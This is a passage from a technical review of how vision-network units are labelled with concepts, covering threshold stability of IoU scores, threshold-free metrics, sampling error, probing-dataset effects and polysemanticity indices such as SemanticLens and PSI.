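so $S^1$ is simply the sum of the IoUs. They leave out the division by the number of directions because they want to compare sets of different sizes in absolute terms, which also means that a larger set can score higher just by being larger. $S^2$ counts distinct labels in place of detectors, and works out as the sum, over the labels that occur, of the best IoU for each. Ten directions that all detect "sky" add ten scores to $S^1$ but only one to $S^2$.

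Both $S^1$ and $S^2$ are computed at a fixed activation threshold. Doumanoglou and colleagues use a threshold learned together with each set of directions, or the usual top 0.5% for ordinary units. The scores therefore don't show whether a unit's label would change at a slightly looser threshold. Doumanoglou and colleagues also choose labels on one part of the probing dataset and compute the scores on another. This is worth copying, because picking the best of hundreds of concepts on the same images used for scoring makes the match look better than it is.

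### Measures that vary the activation threshold

Losch and colleagues noticed that AUiC relies on a single threshold per unit and added a second quantity to deal with it. They keep the label $c^*$ and take the area under the unit's mIoU curve as the threshold varies:

$$\Lambda_k=\int \mathrm{mIoU}_{k,c^*}(\theta)\,d\theta$$

A unit that overlaps perfectly with one concept at every threshold has an area equal to its best score. If it also responds to other concepts, but more weakly, the area is smaller. Their stability measure $S$ applies the AUiC formula to these areas and divides by the AUiC itself, which simplifies to

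$$S=\frac{\sum_k\max(0,\,\Lambda_k-0.5)}{\sum_k\max(0,\,m_k-0.5)}$$

Losch and colleagues' measure is a direct attempt to quantify threshold stability and the closest published counterpart of the normalised area. However, it gives one figure for a whole layer, and they don't state the limits of the integral over θ. Different ranges of θ would give different values, and the comparison with the best score makes sense only if the range has length 1 or the integral is an average.

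For the ordinary layers they tested, $S$ was between 0.03 and 0.10. Because the measure subtracts 0.5 from every score, these values do not mean that labels hold at 3 to 10% of thresholds. A unit with a best mIoU of 0.60 and an average of 0.51 has a ratio of 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. If its average were 0.49, it would add nothing to the numerator, though the two units hardly differ. The low values do show that average scores fall most of the way back to what a blank mask would get for a rare concept.

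At the other extreme, layers whose outputs are only ever 0 or 1 had a stability of about 0.94. This is almost automatic, because nearly every threshold gives them the same mask. A 0-or-1 unit that fired equally for cats and cars would also be stable, so high stability doesn't show that a unit responds to one concept. A unit can also have low stability and still be a good detector at its best threshold. Losch and colleagues say that a unit with weak responses to several concepts "can be inspectable but is not stable". The two measures can move in opposite directions: in one test, changing the activation function doubled a layer's stability to 0.20 while its AUiC fell to a third. *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, by Losch, Fritz and Schiele, gives a shorter account of AUiC without the stability measure, so a reader who knows only that version could take AUiC to cover both.

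A different measure comes from work on attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to one prediction. Researchers evaluate these maps much as they evaluate a unit's activation maps, by thresholding the map and scoring how well it matches a marked region. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, computed this score at ten thresholds, from the top 1% of the map to all of it. They define the *stable fraction* as the share of thresholds on the final plateau of the score curve, where the score differs from its last value by at most 5% of the curve's total range.

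This definition needs to be changed for units. The last value on the curve comes from a mask that covers the whole map, where IoU is just the share of the image that the marked region takes up. A curve can therefore have a large stable fraction because it settles early at a value that doesn't depend on the map. On images of simple shapes, the IoU curve for one common attribution method reached its plateau only when the mask kept 90% of the map. For a unit, it would make more sense to look for a plateau around the peak of the curve, or around the usual 0.5%.

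The ten settings are also unevenly spaced, with six of them at 30% or below. A plateau from 50% to 100% covers half of the range but only four of the ten settings. Karagoz and colleagues also report the interquartile range of the scores (the spread of the middle half), which doesn't require choosing an end point. As with the normalised area, a low spread can still come from a curve that is low everywhere.

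They also compared thresholded scores with "soft" ones that use the map's values without thresholding. Soft IoU, for instance, divides the sum of the smaller of the two values at each position by the sum of the larger. The two rankings of the evaluation set-ups agreed moderately well on the simplest images, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but on chest scans the correlation was −0.17. Thresholding can evidently change the conclusion as well as the score, and Karagoz and colleagues recommend reporting the stability of any thresholded score alongside the score itself.

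### Measures without a threshold

Another option is to use a metric that doesn't require choosing a threshold. Common ones are AUROC, average precision and correlation. All three implicitly average over every possible threshold, but they weight the thresholds differently.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel of the concept activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen pixel outside it, with ties counting half. It equals the area under the curve that plots the share of concept pixels that the mask includes against the share of other pixels it includes, as the threshold drops. The horizontal axis is the share of other pixels, so thresholds that admit many of them get most of the weight. For a rare concept, masks covering up to 4% of positions span only about 4% of that axis, so nearly all of it corresponds to thresholds looser than any that Zhou and colleagues tried.

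Average precision sets a threshold at the activation of each concept pixel, computes the share of each resulting mask that lies on the concept, and averages these shares. It therefore gives more weight to activation ranges that contain more of the concept's pixels. If every horse pixel is among a unit's top 2% of activations, looser thresholds don't affect the score.

Correlation compares the activation *a* with the concept label *c*, which is 1 on the concept and 0 elsewhere. Its link with thresholds is less obvious. For activations that are never negative, the covariance, which is the top half of the correlation, equals

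$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,c)=\int_0^\infty\Big[P(a>\theta,\ c=1)-P(a>\theta)\,P(c=1)\Big]\,d\theta$$

The bracket measures how much more often the mask and the concept coincide than they would by chance. Correlation sums this excess over thresholds at all activation values, then divides by the spread of the activations and of the labels. Stronger responses therefore count at more thresholds.

These differences matter for units with secondary responses. Suppose a unit fires equally strongly on horses and cars, each of which covers 0.1% of the pixels, and on nothing else. For "horse", its average precision is about 0.5 and its correlation about 0.71, but its AUROC is 0.9995 because cars make up only about 0.1% of non-horse pixels. If cars activated the unit somewhat less than horses, average precision and AUROC would both be 1, and only the correlation would still reflect the response to cars.

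Oikarinen and colleagues tested for this kind of insensitivity, although they weren't studying thresholds. They model a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to one concept OR another, so a description that names only one of them is too specific. The test mentioned earlier, which deletes half of a concept's labels, simulates a description that is too specific. A second test doubles the number of labels at random to simulate one that is too broad. A metric passes if its score drops by at least 0.001 for more than 90% of the neurons in both tests.

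They treat the description as predicting the neuron, so they call the versions described above, in which the activation predicts the concept, "inverse". AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates.

| Metric | Score drops when labels are missing | Score drops when there are extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 94% of neurons | 99.8% | pass |
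| Correlation | 99% | 99.9% | pass |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | borderline |
| Inverse AUC (AUROC) | 53% | 99.99% | fail |

The borderline verdict on inverse AUPRC is rather harsh here, because the metric fails only in a theoretical case where the concept is present in half of the inputs, which is far from true of most visual concepts. The failure of AUROC is more serious. Oikarinen and colleagues trace most failures to rare concepts, for which a high AUROC can hide a second response.

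They also checked how well each metric ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones for neurons whose function is known, such as those in a network's output layer. Correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81, inverse AUC 0.76, and inverse AUPRC 0.69, where 1 is perfect. They suggest that correlation does better than IoU because thresholding discards information and because one threshold rarely suits every neuron. This also supports varying the threshold.

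Correlation is probably the best single measure of how well a concept describes a unit across all activation levels. It can't replace the score curve, because an average over thresholds doesn't show at which thresholds the concept stops matching the unit. None of the published measures covered here records whether a different concept becomes the best match as the threshold changes. Even the stability measure of Losch and colleagues follows a single label across thresholds.

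### A procedure for testing a unit

No published protocol combines these pieces. The following order is a construction that tries to avoid the problems above.

1. **Choose the range of thresholds before looking at the labels.** From 0.25% to 4% in equal ratios would match Zhou and colleagues. Stop earlier if the unit's activation is zero at more than 96% of positions, since a mask of 4% would then include zeros picked arbitrarily.
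2. **Choose the score.** IoU allows comparison with earlier work. Repeat the analysis with mIoU, and treat a change of label that appears under only one of them as a possible effect of concept size.
3. **Draw the curve for every concept.** Pick the unit's label on one half of the images and compute the curves on the other half. Merge near-synonyms first, so that a switch between them doesn't count as instability.
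4. **Summarise.** Report the top share together with the peak score, and add the floor share or normalised area if the size of the decline matters. State the range and spacing each time.
5. **Compare with baselines.** Compute the same summaries for an untrained network and for masks of the same size and shape paired with the wrong images. A label that is equally stable there says nothing about what the unit has learned.

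The curves also contain sampling error. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) study this in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, where "stability" means that a neuron keeps its label when the probing images change but the threshold doesn't. For neurons of a ResNet-50, they drew a new set of images at random from the probing dataset 100 times, with repeats allowed, labeled the neurons again each time, and recorded how often each label came up.

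Their bound on the error of an IoU score shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs in the union of response and concept. With 1,000 independent inputs in the union, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.04, as large as the detector cut-off. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so the effective number of inputs is closer to the number of images than the number of pixels, and the curve for a rare concept may be quite unreliable at strict thresholds. In a simulation where the concept appeared in one input out of a thousand, AUROC estimates converged much more slowly than IoU estimates.

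Yan and colleagues can guarantee that their method finds the right label only if that label leads all others by some margin. There is no margin where two score curves cross, so the label near the crossing will often depend on which images are in the sample. Repeating the whole procedure on resampled images shows how wide this range of thresholds is. If "horse" and "brown" each win about half of the resamples at τ = 2%, the result at that threshold is a tie, and the top share should have an error bar that reflects this uncertainty.

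## How do weaker responses to other concepts lower stability?

A weaker response to a second concept does not affect a unit's score for the first while the activation threshold stays above that response. Once the threshold drops below it, positions that show the second concept enter the mask, and the first concept makes up a smaller share of it. How far the score then falls depends on how common the two concepts are, and on whether the threshold is an activation value or a share of positions.

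### An invented example

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 positions, of which 200 show concept A, another 200 show concept B, and the rest show neither. A *clean unit* gives values spread evenly from 6 to 10 on A, and values from 0 to 2 everywhere else. A *mixed unit* does the same, except that its values on B are spread evenly from 3 to 7. Its response to B is a secondary response, and its highest values on B overlap with its lowest values on A.

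| Activation threshold | Clean unit, IoU with "A" | Mixed unit, IoU with "A" | Mixed unit, IoU with "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 7, both masks consist of the same 150 positions, all of which show A. At 6, both contain the whole of A, but the mixed unit's mask also has 50 positions of B, so its score is 200/250. At 4, it has 150 positions of B and scores 200/350. Once a mask contains all of A, the score is simply

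$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A|}{|A|+e}$$

where *e* is the number of other positions in the mask. The strength of the secondary response doesn't appear in this formula, since a position just above the threshold costs as much as one far above it. What matters is how many such positions there are compared with the size of A. If A covered 2,000 positions, the 150 positions of B would lower the score only to 0.93. If A covered 20, they would lower it to 0.12. The same secondary response therefore does most damage to labels for rare concepts.

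Over thresholds from 2 to 10, the mean score is 0.75 for the clean unit and 0.54 for the mixed one. The floor share, which is the share of thresholds at which the score is at least 0.6, is 70% for the clean unit and 41% for the mixed one. The normalised area differs less, at 0.75 and 0.67, because B also lowers the mixed unit's peak from 1.00 to 0.80.

The top share, the share of thresholds at which "A" is the best label, barely reflects the mixed unit's second response. "A" beats "B" at every threshold above 3 and ties with it below that, so the mixed unit keeps its label over 88% of the range. If the list of labels also includes "A or B", that label fits the mixed unit better than "A" below a threshold of about 5.3, and the top share of "A" drops to 58%. The clean unit keeps the label "A" throughout, because half of the positions covered by "A or B" don't activate it.

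The mixed unit's best single label also depends on the size of the second concept. If B covered 400 positions instead of 200, "B" would become the best single label at thresholds below about 4.4, even though the unit still responds more strongly to A.

### Why a fixed share of positions can hide the second response

Network Dissection sets the threshold so that a share τ of positions falls in the mask. This gives a quite different result for the same two units.

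| τ | Positions in the mask | Highest possible IoU with "A" | Clean unit | Mixed unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 3% | 300 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4% | 400 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third column is the ceiling on IoU that earlier sections used. It follows from the definition. If the concept covers a share *p* of the positions, the overlap between mask and concept can't be larger than the smaller of the two, and their union can't be smaller than the larger. So

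$$\mathrm{IoU}\le\frac{\min(\tau,p)}{\max(\tau,p)}$$

A covers only 2% of the positions, so the clean unit's score drops from 1.00 at τ = 2% to 0.50 at τ = 4%, even though it reaches the ceiling at every τ. This drop does not indicate a second concept. At τ = 4% the mask must contain 400 positions, and only 200 of them can show A. The other 200 are noise in the clean unit and B in the mixed unit, but both units get the same score.

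This happens because the IoU for a mask of *m* positions that includes *i* positions of A is *i*/(*m* + |A| − *i*). For a given *m*, it depends only on how many positions of A are in the mask. The two units' scores therefore differ only between τ = 1.5% and τ = 2.5%, where some positions of B outrank some positions of A. If the mixed unit's values on B stopped at 6, the two curves for "A" would be identical. When τ is on the horizontal axis, a secondary response that is always weaker than the main one doesn't affect the main concept's curve.

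A score at a tight threshold reveals especially little about such a response. At the usual 0.5%, both units score 0.25, even though one of them also responds to B. That score would be an excellent result in Network Dissection.

Dividing each score by its ceiling corrects for the size of A but doesn't reveal the response to B, since the mixed unit's corrected scores still average about 0.97 over evenly spaced shares from 0.25% to 4%. Seeing that response requires drawing the curves of other concepts. At τ = 4%, "B" scores 0.50 for the mixed unit and about 0.01 for the clean one, while "A or B" scores 1.00 for the mixed unit and 0.34 for the clean one.

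Few papers give readers enough information to check for this effect. La Rosa and colleagues include the average areas of a unit's mask and its label among their optional statistics. Publishing both for each unit would take little effort and would let anyone compute the ceiling.

### Do real units behave like this?

The best evidence comes from *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020), which compares several selectivity measures on the same units, mostly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. It uses the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. Many of the units are neurons in layers fc6 and fc7. Each of these neurons gives one number for a whole image, so the measures compare its responses across images and don't use masks.

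Three of their measures cover different parts of a unit's activation range:

- *Precision* is the largest share of the 60 most activating images that belongs to a single class.
- *CCMAS* (class-conditional mean activation selectivity) compares a unit's average activation on a class, μ_A, with its average on all other images, μ_other. It equals (μ_A − μ_other)/(μ_A + μ_other).
- *Maximum informedness* looks for the threshold that best separates a class from everything else. It is the share of the class above that threshold minus the share of other images above it.

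Unit 1199 in fc6 has a precision of 0.98 for Monarch butterflies, since 59 of its top 60 images show one. But the dataset has 1,241 Monarchs, so those 59 are only 5% of them. The unit's IoU at this threshold is 59/1,242, or 0.0475. The highest IoU any unit could reach at such a tight threshold is 60/1,241, or 0.0483, so unit 1199 does almost as well as possible, like the mixed unit at τ = 0.5%.

The match looks much worse at lower activations. At the threshold that best separates Monarchs from other images, the unit's informedness is 0.82, yet more than 99% of the images above the threshold are not Monarchs. And 72 Monarchs don't activate the unit at all.

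The 99% figure is less damning than it sounds, because Monarchs are only 0.17% of the images. If 90% of Monarchs and 8% of other images exceeded some threshold, the informedness would also be 0.82, but about 98% of the images above the threshold would show something else. Even so, tens of thousands of images without Monarchs activate the unit fairly strongly. Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to unidentified features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If so, the unit has a single response with a misleading name, and the result doesn't establish that it responds to a second concept.

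Other units in the study look more like mixtures. For unit 0 in fc7, CCMAS is 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", while the class with the highest precision is "orangutan", at only 0.14. People saw dogs in the synthesised images for unit 183 in the last convolutional layer, and the photograph that activates it most shows a retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS is "monitor". A unit's label evidently depends heavily on which activations are counted.

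CCMAS is a poor guide to second concepts, though. Gale and colleagues point out that it can reach its maximum of 1 when a single image of a class activates the unit and no other image does. It is also high for several classes in most units. In fc7, CCMAS averages 0.848 for the best class and 0.831 for the runner-up. So the maypoles and chainsaws may be only two of many classes with similar averages.

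Across AlexNet's units, precision and maximum informedness correlate at only 0.15. The purity of a unit's 60 strongest images is therefore a very weak predictor of how well the unit separates the same class, or any other, over its full range of activations.

Gale and colleagues also tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them of buses. For two scene-trained VGG-16 units, both with an IoU of 0.15, buses made up 45% and 53% of the 100 most activating images. For a scene-trained GoogLeNet unit with an IoU of 0.17, they made up 27%. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus", 0.11, had no buses among its top 100, though its average activation was about three times as high on buses as on other images (72.5 against 22.8). This unit seems to respond to buses, but only as a secondary concept,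 at least on these photographs.

This comparison is a bit unfair to Network Dissection. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so responding to a bus in the background of a photograph with another label counts against a bus unit. Gale and colleagues conclude that none of the units should be called an object detector. They admit that the required level of selectivity is a matter of terminology, so their numbers are more useful than this conclusion.

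These networks are old, but newer work supports the criticism of the measures. In the 2025 tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, extra labels never lowered the score of a measure they call "recall", which is close to Gale's precision. When labels were missing, the plain difference of means, which is similar to CCMAS, dropped for only 60% of neurons.

Even correlation failed when it was computed on just 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. Extra labels then lowered its score for only 60% of neurons. Such a sample contains few inputs with mid-range activations, where a secondary response like B would be.

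### Telling a second concept from other causes

IoU can fall because the mask includes positions where the concept is absent, or because it misses positions where the concept is present. To tell these causes apart, it helps to compute the share of the mask that lies on the concept and the share of the concept that lies inside the mask.

If a label names only one of a polysemantic unit's concepts, the unit's mask also contains positions where that concept is absent. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the opposite case, a unit that responds only to flying birds. The label "bird" is too generic for this unit, and its mask misses perched birds. Zhou and colleagues mention a similar case, a unit that detects the leg of a wooden stool and would get a low score for "chair".

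As the threshold drops from 7 to 4, the share of the mixed unit's mask that lies on A falls from 1 to 0.57, while the share of A inside the mask rises to 1. A second response would lower the share of the mask on the concept, but several other things can too.

If the annotators had left half of A unmarked, only half of the clean unit's mask would appear to lie on A at every threshold above 2. The mixed unit's share instead starts at 1 at the tightest threshold and falls as the threshold is loosened. A mismatch at tight thresholds therefore suggests either gaps in the annotation or a second concept as strong as the first, and someone has to look at the images to find out which. The pattern is less clear if annotators mostly miss small or blurred objects, because these may activate the unit weakly.

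In one comparison by La Rosa and Gilpin, replacing human annotations with those from one of five segmentation set-ups raised the average IoU in the lowest activation range from 0.077 to between 0.189 and 0.269. The share of the activated area that lay on the label rose from 9% to between 28% and 50%, while the share of the label that was activated hardly changed. We would expect this if the human annotations had left many pixels unmarked. But each set of annotations also leads to its own choice of labels, and some of the gain may come from labels that cover more of the image.

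**Co-occurring context** can lower stability because a unit's value at one position depends on a wider area of the image. A horse unit can therefore have a high value on the grass next to a horse, and loosening the threshold will add some of this grass to the mask. The simplest check is to look at images with grass and no horses. If they rarely activate the unit, "grass" is a poor description of what it responds to.

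La Rosa and colleagues suggest a more direct test called label masking, which blanks out everything except the labeled region and measures how much the activation changes. If a weak response to grass disappears once the horse is masked, the response depended on the horse. The test requires running the network again on altered images, and a patch of grass with blank surroundings is unusual enough that it may itself change the activation. I would trust the result more if it also held for natural images of grass without horses.

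The weaker responses might belong to a category that includes the first concept, as when a unit responds strongly to horses and less strongly to other animals. Comparing the category's score with the combination's can test this. Suppose that category C consists of A, B and a third kind of thing that also covers 200 positions but doesn't activate the mixed unit. At a threshold of 4, "C" scores 350/600, or 0.58, and "A or B" scores 0.88, so the unit clearly doesn't respond to the category as a whole. If it did respond to the third kind, "C" would score better and the broader label would be more plausible.

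There is a catch in using combined labels, since *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) warns that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. A little algebra shows why. Suppose B doesn't overlap with A, and that *b*_in of its positions are inside the mask and *b*_out outside. Adding "or B" to the label raises the score whenever

$$\frac{b_{\text{in}}}{b_{\text{out}}}>\mathrm{IoU}_A$$

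If a unit scores 0.04 on A, adding B to its label improves the score when the mask contains 3.9% of B. A mask that covers 4% of all positions contains about 4% of an unrelated concept, so at loose thresholds almost any addition can improve a weak label. The evidence for a second concept is better if it is much more common inside the mask than in the images overall. For the mixed unit at τ = 4%, the mask contains all of B, 25 times as much as expected by chance.

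**Coarse activation maps.** A looser threshold also tends to add the ring of intermediate values that interpolation leaves around an object. For a square object 20 pixels wide, a ring 4 pixels wide gives an IoU of (20/28)², or 0.51. For a square 100 pixels wide, the same ring gives 0.86. The enlarged map can also be off by a few pixels, as Zhou and colleagues mention. A shift of 4 pixels to one side lowers the IoU of a perfect mask to 0.67 for the small square, but only to 0.92 for the large one.

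These errors occur close to the object, so one can rule them out by ignoring a margin around each annotated region, or by counting only the extra positions in images that don't contain the concept. Responses to a second concept that appears in other images will still be counted under both checks. If the second concept always appears next to the first, neither check is enough to distinguish it from these errors.

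### The choice of probing images

Changing the images can also change a unit's label. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied Network Dissection to a ResNet18 trained on scenes, once with images from ADE20K and once with images from Pascal, another part of Broden. Of the 123 units that passed the detector cut-off on both, about half got very different labels (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). Unit 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" on ADE20K, with an IoU of 0.069, and "horse" on Pascal, with an IoU of 0.171.

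These units may respond to both concepts and get the label of whichever is more common in the images. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units score above 0.04 for both labels. I don't find this convincing, because several of the units score exactly 0.0 for "bus" on ADE20K, where the usual label for a bus seems to be "autobus", judging by the other units in the same study. Those zeros probably reflect the dataset's vocabulary rather than how the units respond to buses.

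The IoU ceiling is another problem for their argument. When the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, a concept that covers less than 0.02% can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even if all of it activates the unit. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images. If dogs fill an average of 4% of the images they appear in, they cover 0.02% of the pixels in ADE20K, so a real response to dogs could easily fail the test there.

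Unit 185 scores 0.077 for "chair" and 0.014 for "horse" on ADE20K, but 0.011 for "chair" and 0.153 for "horse" on Pascal. The unit may detect two separate concepts, or it may respond to something chairs and horses share, such as thin legs, and scores published at a single threshold aren't enough to tell which.

Changing the images also changes the activation threshold. Network Dissection keeps the top 0.5% of positions in each dataset, so if Pascal has fewer images that strongly activate a unit, the unit's masks there will include weaker activations. A difference between two datasets can therefore come from the change in threshold rather than the change in images. Using the same activation value as the threshold for both datasets would separate these two effects.

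Even within one dataset, a unit's label depends somewhat on which images the dataset happens to include. Yan and colleagues measure this with the resampling procedure described in the previous section, which is a *bootstrap*, a standard statistical method for estimating sampling error. From the 100 runs for each unit, they collect labels, starting with the most frequent, until the collected labels account for at least 95 runs. This gives a short list of candidate labels for each unit.

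They compared three networks, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Base and ViT-B/16, by how often the most frequent label came up and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs. The first two are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches.

| Network Dissection, average over units | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that give the most frequent label | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
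| Labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |

The cause of the striking instability in ConvNeXt-Base is unclear. The network alone doesn't explain it, because CLIP-Dissect, a labelling method that uses a model trained with image captions, gave its most frequent label in 53.7% of runs there. CLIP-Dissect was less stable than Network Dissection on the other two networks, giving its most frequent label in 66.9% of runs for ResNet-50 and 51.2% for ViT-B/16.

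These figures set a baseline for threshold experiments. On average, two random samples can't agree on a unit's label more often than its most frequent label comes up. So at the same threshold, at least 21% of labels would differ between two samples for ResNet-50, and at least 72% for ConvNeXt-Base. If an experiment used a different sample for each threshold and found that 25% of ResNet-50's labels changed, most of that change could be sampling error.

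Running the bootstrap at each threshold, with the same 100 samples throughout, separates the effect of the threshold from the effect of the images. If a unit is labelled "horse" in nearly every sample at τ = 0.5% and "car" in nearly every sample at τ = 4%, the threshold caused the change. If both labels appear in similar proportions at both thresholds, the images caused it. A consistent change from "horse" to "car" still needs the checks for context, categories and concept size.

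A bootstrap only resamples images already in a dataset, so it can't show whether a unit's label would change on another dataset. Unit 239 might be labeled "horse" in all 100 runs on Pascal and "pool table" in all 100 runs on ADE20K. Repeating the threshold experiment on a second dataset with matching concept names is a more demanding test.

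## How can one tell that a unit responds to several distinct concepts?

A unit's label may change with the threshold because the unit responds to several concepts, but context, coarse maps and incomplete annotations can also make it change. A more direct test is to collect the images that activate the unit most and check whether they fall into separate groups.

Telling whether a unit responds to several distinct concepts requires a measure of how similar two images are in content. Many methods use CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP turns any picture or phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to a picture and a caption that fits it. Two photographs of cats therefore have similar embeddings even if few of their pixels match. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same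 way and 0 if they are at right angles.

### Clarity and polysemanticity scores

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, score units in this way. For each unit they take the images with the highest average activation, crop each one to the region that drives the activation, and compute the embeddings **v**₁ to **v**ₙ. The unit's *clarity* is the average similarity over all pairs:

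$$I_{\text{clarity}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}_j)$$

Their *polysemanticity* score sorts the embeddings into clusters, adds up the embeddings in each cluster, and subtracts the clarity of these sums from 1. They always use two clusters, $C_1$ and $C_2$, so there is only one pair to compare and the score simplifies to

$$I_{\text{poly}}=1-\cos\Big(\sum_{i\in C_1}\mathbf{v}_i,\ \sum_{i\in C_2}\mathbf{v}_i\Big)$$

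It is close to 0 if both clusters show much the same thing and close to 1 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose two pictures of the same thing have a similarity of 0.8 and two unrelated pictures have a similarity of 0.1. Some hypothetical units would then have the following scores.

| The unit's 20 strongest images | Clarity | Polysemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cats | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 10 cats and 10 cars | 0.43 | 0.88 |
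| 18 cats and 2 cars | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 20 unrelated things | 0.10 | 0.47 to 0.74 |

Clarity alone can't identify a unit that responds to two concepts. If all 20 images resembled each other vaguely, with a similarity of 0.43 for every pair, the clarity would be the same as for the cats and cars. The polysemanticity score distinguishes these two cases, since it would be only 0.12 for the vaguely similar images.

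But the polysemanticity score ignores cluster size, so two stray cars count as much as ten. It can also be high for a unit whose images have nothing in common, depending on how the algorithm splits them. To rule this out, one can compute the clarity within each cluster, which is 0.8 for the cats and cars and 0.1 for the unrelated images.

*PURE* does something similar with the 100 images that most strongly activate each of 2,048 units in a ResNet. It splits each unit's images into two clusters with K-means and measures how much closer together the images are within the clusters than in the whole set. They are much closer for a few hundred units, including unit 696, where one cluster shows dog faces. Unit 1028 responds to human arms, and its images are close together without any split. Unit 1177's images are far apart, and they are only slightly closer within the clusters.

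Dreyer and colleagues compared both approaches with human judgement. Participants looked at a unit's 20 strongest image patches and said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. The polysemanticity score matched their answers better than either clarity or the gain in clarity from clustering. Across the studies, which involved more than 200 people, the computed scores correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74.

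This is good evidence that the scores capture what people see in a set of images, but weaker evidence about the units. Participants saw only the patches that activated each unit most strongly, so the study can't show whether a unit with a single theme also responds to something else at lower activations. The analysis also counted "no common theme" as halfway between one theme and several, which favours a score that gives incoherent units an intermediate or high value.

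Dreyer and colleagues trained networks on a small part of ImageNet with and without a penalty on large activations. The penalty lowered the average polysemanticity score of a ResNet34 from 91.5% to 67.0%. These percentages are averages of the units' scores, not the share of units that are polysemantic. In a VGG-13, the penalty raised clarity from 41.8% to 52.1% while polysemanticity stayed at about 83%, so units can evidently become clearer without becoming less polysemantic.

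### The Polysemanticity Index

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) proposes a Polysemanticity Index (PSI) that requires more than separate clusters. The index uses CLIP to embed the 50 image patches that most activate a unit, then scores whether the patches form separate clusters, whether those clusters match the dataset's class labels, and whether they have clear names.

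1. **Cluster quality, *S*.** K-means splits the patches into two, three, four or five clusters. For each patch, let *a* be its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and *b* its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The patch's silhouette is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), which is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters. *S* is the average silhouette for the best number of clusters, or 0 if that average is negative.
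2. **Alignment with labels, *Q*.** This is the normalised mutual information between the clusters and the classes of the images that the patches come from. It is 1 if each cluster contains exactly one class and 0 if knowing a patch's cluster says nothing about its class.
3. **Distinctness under CLIP, *D*.** CLIP compares the average embedding of each cluster with 1,602 text prompts. *D* is the gap in similarity between the best prompt and the runner-up, averaged over clusters. A large gap means that one description fits much better than the rest.

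Each of these scores can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar calibrate it against a null distribution, meaning the values it takes when there is nothing to find. For *Q*, they shuffle the cluster assignments 20 times and recompute the score. They then express the real score as a number of standard deviations above the null average and squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\hat{Q}=\sigma\left(\frac{Q-\mu_Q}{\sigma_Q}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \mathrm{PSI}=\hat{S}\cdot\hat{Q}\cdot\hat{D}$$

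Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled scores. A score at chance level becomes 0.5, so a unit at chance on all three scores has a PSI of 0.125.

Gupta and Kumar compare the multiplication to a logical AND, but it is a fairly soft one. A unit with perfect scores on two components and a chance-level score on the third gets 0.5, while a unit one standard deviation above chance on all three gets only 0.39.

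The calibration of *S* has a more serious problem. According to the paper, the null comes from rotating all the embeddings together. A rotation doesn't change the distances between them, so the silhouette should stay the same and *S* should do no better than chance at telling real units from the null. Yet it separates the two perfectly in the network's last stage, with an AUROC of 1.000. The code presumably differs from the paper's description, perhaps by rotating each embedding separately.

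The formula for *D* doesn't quite match its purpose either. It compares each cluster with the prompts but not with the other clusters, so two clusters that both clearly show dogs could get a high score. The prompts also phrase each concept in six ways. Unless the calculation merges these phrasings, the best prompt and the runner-up may name the same concept, and the gap between them would then mostly reflect the wording.

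### What the index finds in a ResNet-50

Gupta and Kumar applied the PSI to an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using small photographs from 200 classes. They looked at layer4, the last of the network's four main stages, and layer3, the stage before it. The PSI separates layer4 units from the null with an AUROC of 0.987, and layer3 units with 0.940. Channel 1680 in layer4 has a high PSI, and its patches split about 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage. Channel 1721, which responds to dog faces, has a lower PSI.

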